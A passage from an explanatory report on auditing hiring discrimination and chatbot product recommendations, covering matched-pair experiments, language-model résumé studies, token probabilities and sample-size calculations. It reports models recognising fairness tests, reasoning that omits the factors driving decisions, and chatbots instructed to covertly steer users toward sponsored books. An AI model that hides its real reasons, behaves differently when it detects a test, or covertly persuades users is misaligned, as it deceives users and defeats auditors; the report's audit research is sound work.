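These tests check only for discrimination against Black applicants. Tests that allow for either direction flag just 8 firms. The researchers had some reason to rule out the other direction, because a joint test found no sign that any firm favoured Black applicants. But with errors of around two points per firm, that test could easily miss a few small gaps in that direction. The finding that many large employers discriminate is secure, although the figure of 23 depends partly on assuming that no firm favours Black applicants.

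Ranking firms is riskier than flagging them, because most differ by less than their margins of error. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, named and graded 97 of the firms. For each pair of firms, they calculated the probability that one discriminates more than the other. They penalised a wrong ordering four times as much as they rewarded a correct one, so ordering a pair is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 80%. Otherwise the method favours a tie.

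This produced only three grades. The expected share of pairs of firms in the wrong order was 3.9%, but the grades' correlation with the true ranking was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding each firm's industry to the calculation raised the correlation to 0.46 and the share of wrong orderings to 5.6%, and it put nine firms in the worst grade instead of two. Using industry means judging a firm partly by its competitors' conduct, which is reasonable when choosing whom to investigate but a poor basis for a penalty.

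### Test accounts and control accounts

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to online platforms and distinguishes five kinds of audit. Researchers can read the code, as Bekavac and Mayer did with X's code, or survey users about what they saw. They can scrape results by sending many requests, as in the study of LinkedIn's candidate search. They can also use software to run "sock puppets", which are test accounts that imitate people, or recruit real people to run the tests.

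Test accounts give the auditor the most control, because the auditor can randomly assign an age or sex to each account, give every account the same history, and send the same request from each at the same time. Recruited users have real histories, but the auditor can't randomly assign their age or sex.

Online systems are noisy, so even identical accounts see different things. In the invented example, two women's accounts making 50 requests each would differ by two or more showings of the vacancy more than half the time. This noise averages out if the auditor subtracts women's showings from men's, but not in a measure that can never be negative, such as the share of search results that differ between two accounts. Noise makes such a measure larger, so a system that ignored sex completely would still appear to treat men and women differently.

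Auditors can measure ordinary noise by adding a control pair whose two members are identical. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues recruited 200 people to search Google, and sent each search at the same time from two fresh browsers with no history. They used the differences between these two browsers to measure noise, and counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation, which affected 11.7% of results on average. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because one search could influence the next for about ten minutes.

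### Résumés read by language models

Employers increasingly use software to screen applicants, and in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that one large supplier, Workday, must face class-action claims of discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions the case as a reason to test language models as recruiters. Models suit matched pairs well because an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names, and the model has no memory of the first when it reads the second.

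Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to answer yes or no to candidates for 6,006 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed only in a distinctively White or Black name. A pair tells the auditor about the gap only when the two answers differ, so the gap is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a yes, minus the number in which only the Black name did, divided by all pairs. Four of the models gave these results:

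| Model and release date | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points, White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap among human employers (which Gao and colleagues give as 1.6). But the model approved 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after a strict correction for multiple tests. Most of the later models also favoured women.

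GPT-5.4-mini gave the two names different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of them may be noise, because models can answer identical requests differently even on their most predictable setting. Control pairs with the same name on both résumés would show how many are noise, but Gao and colleagues report none. Any differences that are not noise mean that individual candidates win or lose because of their names, even though neither race does so on average.

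### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies often found the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models write over two million emails telling applicants whether they had the job, and found that the models tended to favour White applicants. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the direction of the bias depended on race and sex together. Compared with similar White men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to clear a hiring threshold and White women 1.4 points more likely, while Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

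The amount of detail in the request also affects the results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told every model not to discriminate. In simple tests, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 points. Adding an employer's name, location and description of its culture widened the gaps, to as much as 12 points in interview rates in some settings. Every significant gap favoured Black or female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from the employer's description made little difference.

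Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read the reasoning instead of comparing pairs would have missed the effect.

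Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They gave five recent models 12 résumés under 40 names, along with similar sets of loan applications and medical cases, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap for Black names was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out gaps much larger than half a point in either direction. Black candidates' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to be significant after correction.

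Qwen3.5-397B was in both this study and that of Gao and colleagues, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. The résumés may be part of it, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only for a candidate near the borderline, and 12 résumés may include few of those.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested how small a disparity their analysis could detect by planting artificial disparities in the medical rankings and checking whether it recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 of a place at 0.48, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. With a larger sample of hiring rankings, they ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a place. Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 of a place, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured on rankings.

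They also caught the kind of mistake that matched pairs should prevent. In one part of the study, the Black and White candidates had different applications, and new wording seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points. On the same applications, the effect of the wording was about 0.01 points.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as better qualified. But they recommended paying her less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for the man. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models scored women 0.16 points higher on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was clear in four models and not significant in the fifth.

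Even a consistent gap doesn't show whether one group gets a bonus or the other a penalty. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used the same résumé with no name as its baseline. One model rated a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Another rated a weak one lower with any of these names than with no name.

The recent studies suggest that when names affect how current models judge job applicants, the models favour women and Black applicants more often than they disfavour them. The size of the effect varies so much with the request that no single figure describes a model, let alone a commercial hiring product built on one. The direction may plausibly have reversed since 2023, but the evidence is thin because Gao and colleagues tested only one model from that year.

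### What a name signals

A matched pair identifies the effect of a name. Treating that as the effect of race requires a further assumption, because names also suggest social class, age and where someone grew up. Kline and colleagues found no significant variation in how employers treated different first names within the same race and sex, but with only about 1,100 applications per name, they could have missed small differences. They later found in their report card that the names' contact rates cluster around two values, one for White names and one for Black names, which gives the assumption some support.

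Using many names helps average out the peculiarities of each. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of model-written résumé summaries, uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four races and two sexes. Adding names doesn't help separate the effect of race from that of class if every Black name on the list also suggests a poorer family.

The problem is larger for language models, because race can show up in ways other than a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names generally produced little average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced a larger one. In GPT-5.2's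 legal advice, some cues favoured Black users while others disadvantaged them.

The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Changes in the answers had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue, and 0.66 between different cues for the same race. These results are for advice rather than hiring, but résumés also contain cues other than names. When Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. An audit that finds no effect of names therefore hasn't shown that a model ignores race.

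### Fictitious applicants and real ones

A correspondence experiment measures how employers treat applications that researchers write. Kline and colleagues point out that such a study can miss discrimination at later stages of hiring, or against people with different qualifications. Real applicants also choose where to apply. If Black workers avoid the worst employers, fewer of them lose a contact there than the experiment implies, though having to avoid those employers is also a harm. The number of lost contacts in the labour market could therefore be higher or lower than the 860 in the experiment.

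Language models are harder to audit because they can often recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for. The answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four candidates equal every time. These ties may simply reflect identical qualifications rather than recognition of the test, because the models gave the same tied rankings to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

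The researchers disguised the test by mixing candidates of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions then mentioned a fairness test. With this design, however, the auditor can no longer compare two candidates within a single request and has to find the effect of race across many requests.

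### One path through a personalised system

A recommender learns from what each account does, so a small chance event early on can change what the account sees later. Suppose an account that clicks on the invented vacancy in its first session sees it in 12% of later requests, and an account that doesn't click sees it in 8%. Half of all accounts click. An auditor who sends 10,000 requests from one account will estimate that account's probability to within about 0.6 points, but the estimate will still be about 2 points away from the 10% average across accounts.

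Comparing one man's account with one woman's is no better. If only the man's account happened to click on something, the auditor would find a large and highly statistically significant gap even in a system that ignores sex. Auditors can avoid this by running many accounts of each kind and treating each account, not each request, as one observation. Kline and colleagues similarly grouped applications to the same job when they calculated their margins of error.

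The auditor also has to decide how the accounts behave. If they never click, the auditor will miss any shift that depends on clicking. If the men's and women's accounts follow different scripts, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of stated sex. Giving both the same script solves that problem but leaves out how real men's and women's different habits affect what they see. The experiment can show that a platform responds to an account's stated sex, but the auditor also needs data from real users to measure how much less often real women see the vacancy.

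## Measuring the recommendation probabilities of language models

A shopping site's logs record how often it shows each product. Outsiders have no such logs for a chatbot, so they usually ask it for recommendations many times and count how often it names each product. Anyone with access to the model can also read the probabilities it assigns to words. This is far more precise than counting, but the probability of a word can differ from the probability that the model recommends the product.

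### Counting mentions

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* defines *Brand Recommendation Probability* as the chance that a brand appears among the first k names in an answer. The estimate is the fraction of repeated answers that include the brand.

Before the main experiment, the researchers listed the competing brands, mostly from market data. An auditor who builds the list from the models' answers will miss brands that the models never name. When the researchers asked six models for a cordless drill, 40 times each, DeWalt, Makita and three other brands appeared in every answer, and Craftsman, an established American brand, appeared in none. Even with no mentions in 40 answers, a model's true probability of naming Craftsman could still be as high as about 7%. When the researchers described a buyer's needs, such as weekend projects at home, Craftsman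 appeared in 35% of answers. Its recommendation probability depends heavily on which requests the auditor chooses.

Software can miscount how often a model names a brand. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) describes software that searched 3,750 answers for brand names and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of them. The software was matching the letters "ey" inside other words, and a corrected search found the firm in 437.

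Counting answers is also imprecise. If an item's true probability is 10%, an estimate from 40 answers has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, about 50 times the 0.09-point shift that the bonus gives the favoured item in the invented system.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Before a language model writes each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, and some companies' developer interfaces provide a few of them. The probability of a name is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token of a two-token name has a probability of 0.2, and the second has a probability of 0.5 after the first, the name has a probability of 0.1.

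These readings have no sampling error, so comparing two of them could reveal a shift from 0.1000 to 0.1009. *How Language Models Learn Taste* used them to track brand preferences through the stages of a model's training. At each stage, the researcher gave the model a list of three brands, started its reply with "I'd pick", and read the probability that each brand would come next.

A chatbot's reply seldom starts with a brand, so a brand's probability as the first token can be much lower than the probability that the chatbot recommends it. Suppose a reply opens with the brand's name 10% of the time and with "Sure" the other 90%, and that after "Sure" the model recommends the brand 30% of the time. The brand's recommendation probability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37%, but its first-token probability is only 10%. To calculate the recommendation probability exactly, the auditor would have to add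 up the probabilities of every sequence of tokens that leads to the name. There are far too many sequences to list, so in practice the auditor samples replies and counts how many recommend the brand.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave models multiple-choice survey questions and compared the option with the most probable first token to the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Some mismatches came from refusals and some from conversational openings. Stricter format instructions reduced the mismatch for most models but did not eliminate it. An example answer in the instructions could also distort the first-token results. When the example was "C", the largest model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

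*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable when researchers altered the questions. Both studies tested models that are now old, but *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a related result for a recent one. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 assigned a probability of 0.995 to its most likely opening token for maths problems. When the researchers forced it to begin with one of its less likely tokens, it got almost as many problems right, so a model's near-certainty about its first token can reveal little about its final answer.

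The brand-preference study checked its token probabilities against sampled picks at three training stages of three models. The two measures agreed to within four percentage points in seven of the nine comparisons. In the worst case, the recommended brand had a token probability of 51% but made up 36% of the sampled picks, and this difference changed the training stage at which the preference seemed to shift. Token probabilities are therefore best for comparing two versions of a model on identical text, with a sample of written answers as a check.

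### What repeating a question leaves out

Answers to a repeated question can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should make them identical. In one outside data set that Żatuchin reanalysed, results varied across ten such runs for every combination of model and task. Repeating the question more times averages out this *sampling variance*, but not variation that comes from the wording, the model, the date or the user.

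With m wordings of a request and n answers to each, the squared standard error of the estimated probability is

wording variance / m + sampling variance / (m × n)

Suppose an item has an average probability of 10%, and its probability varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. An auditor can afford 1,000 answers:

| Design | Error from wording | Error from sampling | Total error |
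|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 answers | 4.0 points | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 50 wordings, 20 answers each | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

An auditor who used the first design and reported only the sampling error would claim more than four times the precision the audit had. The last design has the smallest error, but an auditor using it can't tell whether the item appears occasionally for every wording or always for a few.

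*How Language Models Learn Taste* found that the brand models gave most often depended more on the kind of request than on its phrasing. Across 102 models, the most common answer was Nike when they were asked to "name" a running shoe brand and Brooks when they were asked to "recommend" one. When the researcher asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common brand differed from the named one in 26 of 42 categories. Two rewordings of the request to recommend left the most common brand unchanged in at least 34 of 39 categories. An auditor should therefore vary the phrasing while keeping the kind of request fixed.

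Models differ systematically, so averaging their results makes little sense. If one model always names a brand and another never does, the average of 50% describes neither. Differences over time are harder to notice, because a company can change how it runs a model without changing the version name. Żatuchin found no clear drift in a set of brand questions, but the run lasted only 36 minutes. In an outside data set with 100 rounds of political questions to ChatGPT, answers in the second half differed detectably from those in the first in 16% of cases. Alternating the two conditions being compared, instead of running one after the other, keeps drift from being mistaken for a difference between them.

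Who the user is also affects which brands a model recommends. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put a short self-description, such as that of a London business owner, before requests like "best CRM software". They used ten personas and measured how much the recommended brands overlapped using the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of brands that appear in both of two sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one answer lists A, B, C and D and another lists A, B, E and F, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

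Two batches of answers for the same persona had an average overlap of 0.42 to 0.51, depending on the model and its settings, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for different personas. The same-persona comparison serves as a control, and the drop of 0.12 to 0.20 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Market leaders kept their places for most personas, while up to 75% of mid-market brands changed. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, conclude that brands should measure their standing persona by persona. That advice may suit their business, but the data support it. In an audit of harm, however, different recommendations for different personas are not necessarily a fault, because a sole trader and a large company may need different software.

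### Mixed models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3) describes a way to estimate several kinds of variation together. The method was written for benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with right answers, but it also applies to recommendations if we replace "the model got it right" with "the model named the item".

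*Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a particular list of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. An auditor of recommendations can likewise make a claim about 50 specific requests or about what shoppers in general will see. For the first, the auditor needs only enough answers to each request. For the second, the auditor must also account for how the result might differ with another 50 requests. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed list but not in the wider population.

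The method is a *generalized linear mixed model*. For a comparison of an old and a new version of a chatbot, it could take this form:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × version + uᵣ

Here p is the probability that the item appears in an answer to request r, and version is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The *fixed effect* b is the shift between versions, the same for every request. The *random effect* uᵣ is the request's own tendency to produce the item. The model assumes these tendencies follow a bell curve and estimates its width. "Mixed" means the equation has both kinds of effect.

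The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which suits systems that use the softmax formula because adding 0.01 to an item's score raises its log-odds by exactly 0.01. In the invented example, b would therefore equal the bonus. A b of 0.01 moves an item from 1% to 1.01%, from 10% to 10.09%, or from 50% to 50.25%, so a single number can describe a shift across requests where the item is rare and requests where it is common.

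*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives a working example of a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes such as accuracy. The model includes a random effect for each prompt because several answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general.

Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, mentions two tasks on which a set of language models scored about 83%. On one, the models' results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from question to question. Similarly, a brand that appears in 10% of answers overall could appear in a tenth of the answers to every request, or in every answer to a tenth of the requests.

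Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often gave more precise estimates than simple averages. But it requires extra assumptions, and one of them, that log-odds follow a bell curve across requests, may fit recommendations badly. In the cordless-drill experiment, many brands appeared in every answer or in none, so their log-odds are infinite or close to it, and a bell curve describes such extremes poorly. An auditor should plot the raw proportions for each request before relying on the method.

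### Why five runs are seldom enough

Several published brand audits asked each question five times. Żatuchin simulated what such an audit can detect when it asks one model one question under two conditions and compares the number of brands per answer. Żatuchin measured effect size with *Cliff's δ*, which is the probability that a random answer from one condition has more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it has fewer.

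| Effect (Cliff's δ) | Power at 5 runs per condition | Power at 10 runs | Runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.08 | more than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.32 | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.43 to 0.63 | 15 to 25 |
| Very large (0.60) | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 10 to 15 |

With five runs per group, an auditor would miss a large effect more than 80% of the time. With three, the same test can never reach significance. Six answers can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%.

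Żatuchin also reports a measure of reliability, called G, which looks much more encouraging:

G = variance between questions / (variance between questions + sampling variance / number of runs)

In a study that put 250 different questions to three models, the variance between questions was 0.414 and the sampling variance was 0.080, so five runs gave a reliability of 0.96. In a second set of answers, Gemini responded to five versions of one gift question, each about a different recipient. The sampling variance was almost the same, at 0.082, but the variance between questions was only 0.006, so the reliability at five runs was 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52).

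The difference comes almost entirely from the questions. G measures how well an audit can tell one question's average from another's, which is easy when some questions produce many more brands than others. It doesn't measure how well the audit can detect a change in the answers to a single question, so the 0.96 doesn't justify using five runs to look for small shifts.

Żatuchin advises running a pilot of about ten answers per question to estimate the sampling variance and the variance between questions. The number of runs is then 4 × sampling variance / variance between questions, which gives a G of 0.80. For the 250 questions, one run is enough. For the gift questions, the formula gives 56 runs, but there is so little data that the bootstrap interval extends from 19 to infinity. Finding the number of runs needed to detect a shift requires a separate power calculation.

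More runs do not make every comparison conclusive. In the gift data, Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands for husbands and boyfriends and 12.9 for wives and girlfriends. If the auditor treats each recipient as one observation, a two-sided permutation test can divide the four recipients into the two groups in only six ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, however many times Gemini answers.

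The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs for different kinds of audit, based partly on results from synthetic data that the analysis software had substituted for the real answers. The corrected version withdraws those recommendations. Żatuchin is also chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product, and led the studies that supplied the brand data. In a test on three data sets from other researchers, 37 of 39 predictions of reliability held up, but none of those data sets was about brands. All the results concern the number of brands per answer, so they don't carry over directly to one brand's probability. Five runs are too few to estimate that probability, since a brand with a true probability of 10% would never appear in 59% of five-run audits.

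Cost is hardly a reason to avoid repeated runs. At Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent per answer, asking three models 250 questions 15 times each would cost about $56.

### Experiments on steering

Audits of existing chatbots show how much recommendations vary but rarely explain why. Researchers can study the causes by building a chatbot and instructing it to favour certain products.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue. They secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Each participant used either a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers varied how it promoted the sponsored books. Participants were then asked whether they had noticed any bias and which books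 it favoured. The detection score is the share of a participant's guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
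| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The two conditions in the headline comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, differ in both the interface and the instructions. The second and third rows differ only in the instructions, which added 34.4 points. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. All five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced similar results.

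In the second and third conditions, the chatbot displayed sponsored books first in the same kind of panel. An auditor who recorded only names and positions could therefore miss much of the effect, because the chatbot persuaded people through what it wrote about the books. User complaints would not reveal it either, since only 22% of people in the persuasion condition noticed any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot hid its intent. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), an earlier experiment, also found that steering worked, and 39% of its participants failed to guess what the bot was trying to do.

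The experiment shows what a company could do, but not whether any company does it. It is also unclear how much the readers lost. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the book, and those in the persuasion condition kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept them fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and 1 point in the search condition. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably as good as the others on average. Such steering would most clearly hurt the publishers of the other books.

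*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test that a travel company could run on its own chatbot. One language model is told that the company earns a commission and writes a message recommending a holiday package. A second model plays the traveller, reads the message and rates how the package seems, for example how well it fits and how risky it is. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a decision to accept or refuse the package. Liu repeats the process with the same traveller and package, but replaces the message with a plain factual description.

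Over 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, a net difference of 11 pairs. The p-value of 0.003 matches a split of 12 pairs in which the traveller accepted only after the sales message and one in which it accepted only after the plain description. With a different model as the traveller, the increase was 3.50 points, or five pairs. That could not have been significant, because even if all five differences went the same way, the p-value would be 2/32, or about 6%. In a supplementary run of 270 pairs, all eight differences went the same way, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

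Repeating the same case under two messages is sensible, but Liu's suggested wording for a compliance report, 7.7 extra steered recommendations "per 100 paired traveler sessions", could easily mislead. Liu chose pairs close to the threshold between accepting and refusing, where a message is most likely to matter, so the rate among ordinary customers could be much lower. The travellers are simulated, and nobody has checked whether real ones respond similarly. The baseline is a bare description, so the 7.69 points include the effect of any sales language. An auditor could isolate the commission's effect by comparing the message with one the same model writes when told to satisfy the traveller.

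### How a tiny advantage ends total dominance

Language models can prefer a brand without being instructed to. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product in each list had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a recommender with no brand preference would choose it 10% of the time.

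The researchers then put the real brand against a single invented rival and gradually improved the rival. When the products were identical, the rival won about 5% of the time. With the smallest improvement they tested, it won 64% to 80% of the time, depending on whether they improved its rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate by interpolation that a lead of 0.075 stars would have let the rival win half the time.

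The models behave here like a softmax system at a very low temperature, where a small difference in score decides nearly every outcome. In an audit that used identical products, the known brand would therefore win every time, while in an audit of the same model that used products of varied quality, brand would seem hardly to matter. It explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings in Chu and Hou's broader experiment. The harm from this preference depends on how often real products are nearly tied, which neither audit measures.

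The 0.075-star figure is also an average over models that behaved very differently. At the smallest improvement in rating, GPT-4o-mini chose the rival 92% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 83%, and Claude Sonnet 22%.

A recommendation probability near 100% is a poor measure of how strong a preference is, because it has almost no room to rise. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested how sales phrases such as "Recommended by audio experts" affect models' choices between pairs of otherwise matched products. In six test conditions, models chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so the preference looked equally strong in all six. But the price increase needed before models chose that product only half the time ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An auditor who has only the choice rates could therefore miss a large change in such a preference.

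A probability of 50% can also mislead. Models tend to favour the first option listed. If a model always picks the first of two products, and the auditor lists each product first equally often, each will be picked half the time. This looks the same as having no preference between the products, even though the model's choice depended only on their order. Reporting results separately for each order reveals the problem.

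### Developer interfaces and consumer products

Most of these studies used an *API*, the interface companies provide for software developers. An API lets the auditor choose the model version, start every request without a history, and often set the temperature or turn off web search. But shoppers use the consumer product, which may add search results, stored information about the user, and instructions that outsiders can't see.

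Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared chatbot websites with their APIs. They took 117 product questions that real people had asked chatbots and sent each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, without logging in. A fraction of a second after each answer, they sent the same question to the company's API. They also collected the AI Overviews that Google shows above some search results.

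On average, the ChatGPT website and API shared 12.0% of the domains that they displayed as sources, and the Gemini website and API shared 14.8%. As in the persona study, these figures should be compared with the overlap between identical requests, which was only 26.0% for the ChatGPT website and 29.8% for the Gemini website. Much of the disagreement between website and API is therefore ordinary variation, but their overlap is still only about half that of identical requests. The researchers can't tell whether the interface or the model caused the rest, because the ChatGPT website didn't reveal which model it was using.

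The study compared sources between the website and the API, but not the recommended products, so it doesn't show how far an API's recommendation probabilities differ from the website's. It does show that the products recommended on the websites vary a lot when the same question is repeated. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question had an average product overlap of 0.178, compared with 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the software counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

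The systems also differed in how often they expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick". ChatGPT did so in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. These figures don't show whether such wording makes people more likely to buy, but auditors who request only a list of names through an API will miss the difference.

An auditor can use both routes, searching for shifts through the API, where thousands of answers cost little, and then checking the most important shifts on the consumer product. The check will be less precise because websites limit automated access. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, managed only three repeats per question. Regulation may ease that limit in Europe, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine at the end of August 2026. The designation subjects ChatGPT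 to independent audits and to rules on researchers' access to data.

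## How small a shift an audit can detect

An auditor who compares two versions of a chatbot, or employers' replies to two groups of applicants, has to decide how much data to collect. With too little, the auditor will probably miss a small shift, and if they do report one, they will probably get its size badly wrong.

### Requests needed to compare two versions

Suppose the auditor sends n requests to each of two versions of a system, and an item appears in a fraction of about p of the answers. The difference between the two measured fractions has a standard error of

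√[2p(1 − p) / n]

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true shift were exactly that large, only about half of all audits would find it significant, because chance pushes the measured difference down as often as up. For the usual 80% power, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, as Gelman and Carlin explain in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). Setting the shift δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

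n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

| Probability of the outcome | Shift, in percentage points | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 | 6,700 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 118,000 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 2.9 million |
| 10% | 0.09 (the invented bonus) | 1.7 million |

Halving the shift quadruples the data required. The first row matches the hiring experiment of Kline and colleagues, in which employers contacted about a quarter of applicants and the racial gap was 2.1 points. To detect a gap of 0.1 points, such an experiment would need nearly six million fictitious applications. Chatbot requests are much cheaper. At Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent per answer, the 3.5 million answers needed to detect the invented bonus would cost about $17,000, if the company allowed that many requests.

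Enforcing a looser standard, such as the four-fifths rule, takes far less data. An audit would need about 3,200 requests per version to detect a bonus of 0.223, the largest that passes the rule.

A bonus of a given size is hardest to detect when the item is rare. Detecting a bonus of 0.01 takes about 630,000 requests per version if the item normally appears in half of the answers, 1.7 million if it appears in a tenth, and 16 million if it appears in one in a hundred.

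### The smallest shift each design can find

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest shift that an audit of a given size can detect with a stated power. At 80% power it is 2.8 standard errors, so readers can estimate it from a study's sample size or margin of error.

| Data | Minimum detectable effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 requests to each version, item at 10% | about 4 |
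| One employer in the hiring experiment, about 1,000 applications | about 4 to 7 |
| One language model, 24,024 résumé pairs | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| All 108 employers, 83,643 applications | 0.5 |
| The pymetrics records, Black and White applicants | 0.4 |
| The invented company's logs, 100 million requests to each version | 0.012 |

None of the real studies in the table could reliably have detected a shift of 0.09 points, but the invented company handles enough requests to detect one in less than an hour.

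### What direct access saves

Most of the noise in these audits comes from sampling answers. An auditor who can read a model's probabilities directly avoids it, and is left only with the variation in the shift from one prompt to another. If that variation has a standard deviation of σ, the number of prompts needed is

n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

If the invented shift has a standard deviation of 0.01 across prompts, about 960 prompts are enough to detect it. The auditor reads each prompt's probability under both versions, so the audit takes about 1,900 readings instead of 3.5 million answers. If the standard deviation were three times as large, the audit would need nine times as many prompts, which is still only about 8,600.

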